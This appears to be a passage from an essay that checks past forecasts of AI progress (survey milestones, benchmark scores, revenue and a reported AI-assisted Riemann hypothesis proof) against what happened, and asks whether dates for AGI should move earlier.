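| Milestone | Standard | Even chance by | State in December 2026 |
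|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | As good as a fluent but untrained human, for most texts and popular languages | 2024 | Probably reached on time or early |
| School essay | High grades in a high-school history class, and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Reached about three years early |
| Truck driving | Machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Unresolved |
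| Bestselling book | A novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* list | 2049 | Unresolved |

The history essay is the clearest success. Language models were writing competent ones by 2023, and *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, so there is little doubt that newer models can write one. The main uncertainty is whether the essay would pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these programs looked for copied text, so a newly written essay would pass easily. Some schools now also use software that looks for signs of AI writing, and a strict judge might require the essay to pass that too.

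The translation milestone is harder to date because its definition covers "most types of text" and names difficult languages such as Czech and Arabic. Current language models would satisfy most bilingual readers, but it is unclear exactly when models reached that level in all the popular languages.

The forecast date for truck driving is still a year away. In 2025, the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. This shows that machines can do part of the job, but truck drivers also handle snow, city streets, loading bays and breakdowns, and the machine has to be cheaper than a human driver as well as better.

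The bestseller milestone is awkwardly defined because a book's place on the list depends on its author's fame and its publisher's marketing as well as its quality. AI might already be able to write a good enough novel without anyone being able to prove it. By 2023, ESPAI respondents had brought their forecast for this milestone forward by more than ten years.

These four are the survey's best-known milestones, but forecasts for others were further off, some too early and some too late. Respondents gave an even chance that by early 2022 a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. No robot could by then, and in October 2023 researchers were still forecasting when it would become feasible. Respondents also expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050. AI systems now solve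 much harder problems, so that forecast was more than 20 years too late.

If researchers were well calibrated, about half of the milestones would arrive after the date by which they were given a 50 percent chance, so a late milestone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. In 2016 respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, and the dates for all 20 have now passed. Scoring the whole list would be a much better test than a handful of examples. Judging from the examples here, researchers seem to have underestimated progress in writing and mathematics and overestimated it in at least some physical work.

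Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the forecasts for 15 of them had moved later since 2016. Part of this shift was unavoidable, because if researchers in 2016 expected something by 2020 and it still hadn't happened in 2023, any new forecast had to be later. But the organisers kept tasks on the list even if they thought AI had already done them, so some respondents may have given future dates for things the best systems could already do. That is a reason to doubt how closely they were following areas outside their own.

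### The 2018 calibration questions

The 2018 survey, which produced the estimate of an even chance of AI doing 90 percent of human tasks by 2043, also included four questions designed to test its respondents' forecasting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for the probability that level 4 self-driving vehicles, which need no human driver within set limits, would be available by the end of 2019, and that level 5 vehicles, which can drive anywhere, would be available by the end of 2021. They also asked about the quality of the AI company DeepMind's coming milestones. For the fourth question, they asked respondents in Stockholm whether OpenAI's program would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and respondents in Prague whether deepfakes would affect the coming American elections.

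The researchers could not yet evaluate all the questions when they wrote their report, and they published no accuracy scores. Some answers are now clear. Nobody was selling a level 5 vehicle by the end of 2021. The answer for level 4 is less clear, because a few passengers in the Phoenix suburbs could ride without a driver in late 2019, and people could disagree about whether that counts as "available". OpenAI's Dota program lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, so the answer to the Dota question depends on the deadline. The questions about DeepMind and deepfakes are too vague to settle without the exact wording.

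The researchers used a shortcut they called "naïve calibration" instead of scoring the answers. They assumed that nobody without inside information should give a probability of 0 or 100 percent, and 41 of the 157 experts had done so at least once. After the researchers adjusted for job, region, gender and conference, these 41 gave nearly the same dates as the other experts for narrow systems doing 90 percent of tasks. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

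The shortcut is also unfair to some of the 41. A respondent who gave level 5 vehicles a 0 percent chance by 2021 was overconfident but would have scored perfectly on that question. So the survey offers no good evidence about whether the people behind the 2043 date were skilled forecasters.

### Forecasts of test scores for 2025

Much more detailed forecasts have reached their target dates since 2025. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted how well AI would do on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by the end of 2025. The results come from the research group Epoch AI. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

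| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

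Two of the forecasts of test scores were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, which is a good record for a year in which scores changed so much. The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

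These forecasters mostly came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media and were not typical researchers. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. The data don't support the idea that people with earlier dates understand AI better. Forecasters who put that milestone after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who put it earlier. They did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.

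This is probably the survey's most useful result for judging long-range dates. Good short-range forecasts can't settle disagreements about when AI will do most human work, because two people who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree by decades if one of them thinks test scores are a much weaker guide to performance in real jobs.

### What LEAP got wrong

LEAP's experts were less accurate on hard programming. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed.

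The forecast missed by only about three problems, since the set contained 15 and 33 percent is five of them, while 14 percent is about two. One reader noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than any one of those models, but it raised the total number of problems solved by AI by only two.

Still, the error was the usual one of underestimating progress. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters did the same on three other benchmarks, two of which test general knowledge and mathematics.

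LEAP's forecasts for longer tasks look better so far. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the spring of 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

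AI had already made more than four fifths of the expected increase with over seven months left. The forecast was very probably too low, although the final figure for 2026 is not yet in. Some panelists may have seen the new measurement before they answered, which would make the panel look slightly better at forecasting than it was.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2040

In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems. The experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts of 81 percent for the top quarter of them and 30 percent for the bottom quarter.

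On November 20, 2026, 14 years before the deadline, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

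Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

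OpenAI had released a solution to another prize problem in September, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

Under LEAP's squared-error scoring, where zero is perfect, a forecast of 60 percent for something that happens gets a decent score of 0.16. A forecast of 50 percent gets 0.25. The top quarter's 81 percent gets about 0.04, and the bottom quarter's 30 percent gets 0.49. The score ignores timing, so a panelist who gave 60 percent because she expected the breakthrough in the late 2030s gets the same score as one who gave 60 percent but expected it in 2026.

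Forecasts that named a date did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis was about 2054. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. They already knew about Navier–Stokes by then.

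Whether some of these forecasts have come true depends on how much of the work AI did. The Riemann proof clearly counts under LEAP's question, which covered substantial help from AI, but not under the 2023 ESPAI question, which was about AI solving such a problem without human help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone.

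### Who has been closest since 2025?

Todd (2026) makes the widest comparison of recent forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. He is a member of the LEAP panel and also scores himself. The table compares some of his results with figures from the institutes that ran the surveys.

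| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40.7% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026; Todd: 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
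| Combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Other sources mostly support the main scores. The FrontierMath result for 2025 matches Epoch AI's figure. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd gives 53 percent at the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33 percent for GPT-5.2. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two figures may refer to different problem sets. Both are at or above what the median expert expected for 2030.

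His ranking of the groups is less certain. Superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts did on the length of software tasks AI can complete, and gave an even chance of AI managing eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' date. The article also covers only a few questions, and he chose them himself. Forecasters did not always underestimate progress, either. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

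He offers two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, but they usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

An S-shaped curve helps only if the forecaster chooses the right starting score, as results on FrontierMath show. On such a curve, the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant factor each year. The best score was 2 percent before o3, which scored 24 percent, and it reached 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Extending the growth in odds from 2 to 40.7 percent gives a forecast of about 90 percent for September 2026, close to the actual 94. Starting from o3's 24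 percent gives only 55 percent. Both starting scores date from the end of 2024, and a careful forecaster could have defended either.

Company leaders' forecasts look good if judged generously, with allowance for delays. Todd suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. The AI Forecast Ledger marks several of their predictions as misses, but hit-or-miss scoring treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Both records can be right if leaders correctly predict the direction of progress but expect it too soon.

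A few forecasters outside the companies also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI automates programming and then surpasses humans during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

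### Why the errors changed direction

Forecasters may have been too optimistic at first and then overcorrected. Muehlhauser found that the failure of the early predictions had a lasting effect on the field, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see within a few decades. Researchers trained by people who remembered those failures could easily have learned to add a decade or two to any date.

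But the questions also changed. Simon, Minsky and Good were predicting general abilities decades ahead, with no agreed way to measure them, whereas forecasters in 2025 were predicting scores on existing tests, often ones that AI companies were working hard to improve on. A benchmark is most useful when models fail much but not all of it, which is also when scores tend to rise fastest. Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks could therefore still overestimate how soon AI will be able to do human work as a whole.

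The 2016 milestones come closest to linking the two, because they cover a mix of tasks with forecast dates from three to more than 40 years away. Some of those dates were too early and others too late. That makes it hard to apply a single correction to a date for all tasks, since paid work includes tasks as different as writing essays and doing laundry.

Correcting forecasts in proportion to past errors also gives absurd results. LEAP's experts expected AI to reach a certain level of programming skill in five years, and it did so within weeks. If their 2050 date for AGI were wrong by the same proportion, AGI would have arrived during 2026.

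### Should the dates move earlier?

The best argument for earlier dates is that AI has now done things researchers expected to be among the last. In the 2023 ESPAI, for example, they gave a later date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics than for machines beating people at every task. If AI is doing the hardest tasks first, the rest may take less time than people thought.

That argument depends on mathematics being hard in general, not just for people. If AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a respondent could reasonably move her date for "every task" earlier, which would change her forecast for nurses and electricians. She could also reasonably decide that mathematics was easier for machines than she had assumed, and leave that forecast unchanged.

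Yudkowsky gives a different reason to expect earlier dates in the passage Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can test definitively, including improvements to AI. If he is right, progress in mathematics and programming could speed up progress everywhere else, including robotics. The well-known forecasts, including ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2050, were also made before autumn 2026, so they can't reflect the latest results.

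However, most work lacks quick, clear tests. A computer can check a proof in Lean line by line, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever works. A manager has no similar way to check whether she has handled a dispute well, and a patient may not know for years whether a treatment was the right one. Epoch AI similarly notes that benchmarks of AI research use tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once.

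Marcus adds that the Riemann proof does not show that AGI has arrived, since a brilliant human had to steer it. That is fair, but it is a weaker argument against earlier dates for AGI. A few years ago, no human guidance would have got a language model close to such a proof.

Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. Todd notes that AI has had no large effects on economic output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. Slow adoption leaves open whether AI systems can do whole jobs as well as they do tests, though it doesn't refute forecasts of what is feasible. But AI revenue is far higher than almost anyone predicted, presumably because customers find the systems useful.

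The case for earlier dates seems strong for desk work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. It is weaker for 90 percent of all paid tasks, because that total includes physical work and work with no clear right answer, for which the record is limited. It would be reasonable to move the overall date a few years earlier, but moving it to the next year or two would require evidence about those other tasks.

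Some direct evidence could come soon. The 2018 respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do half of all human tasks by 2028, and researchers could check that forecast if they agreed on the tasks and tests beforehand. The respondents' 10 percent chance of AI doing 90 percent of tasks by the same year would be harder to judge, because the forecast could be sound even if the event doesn't happen.
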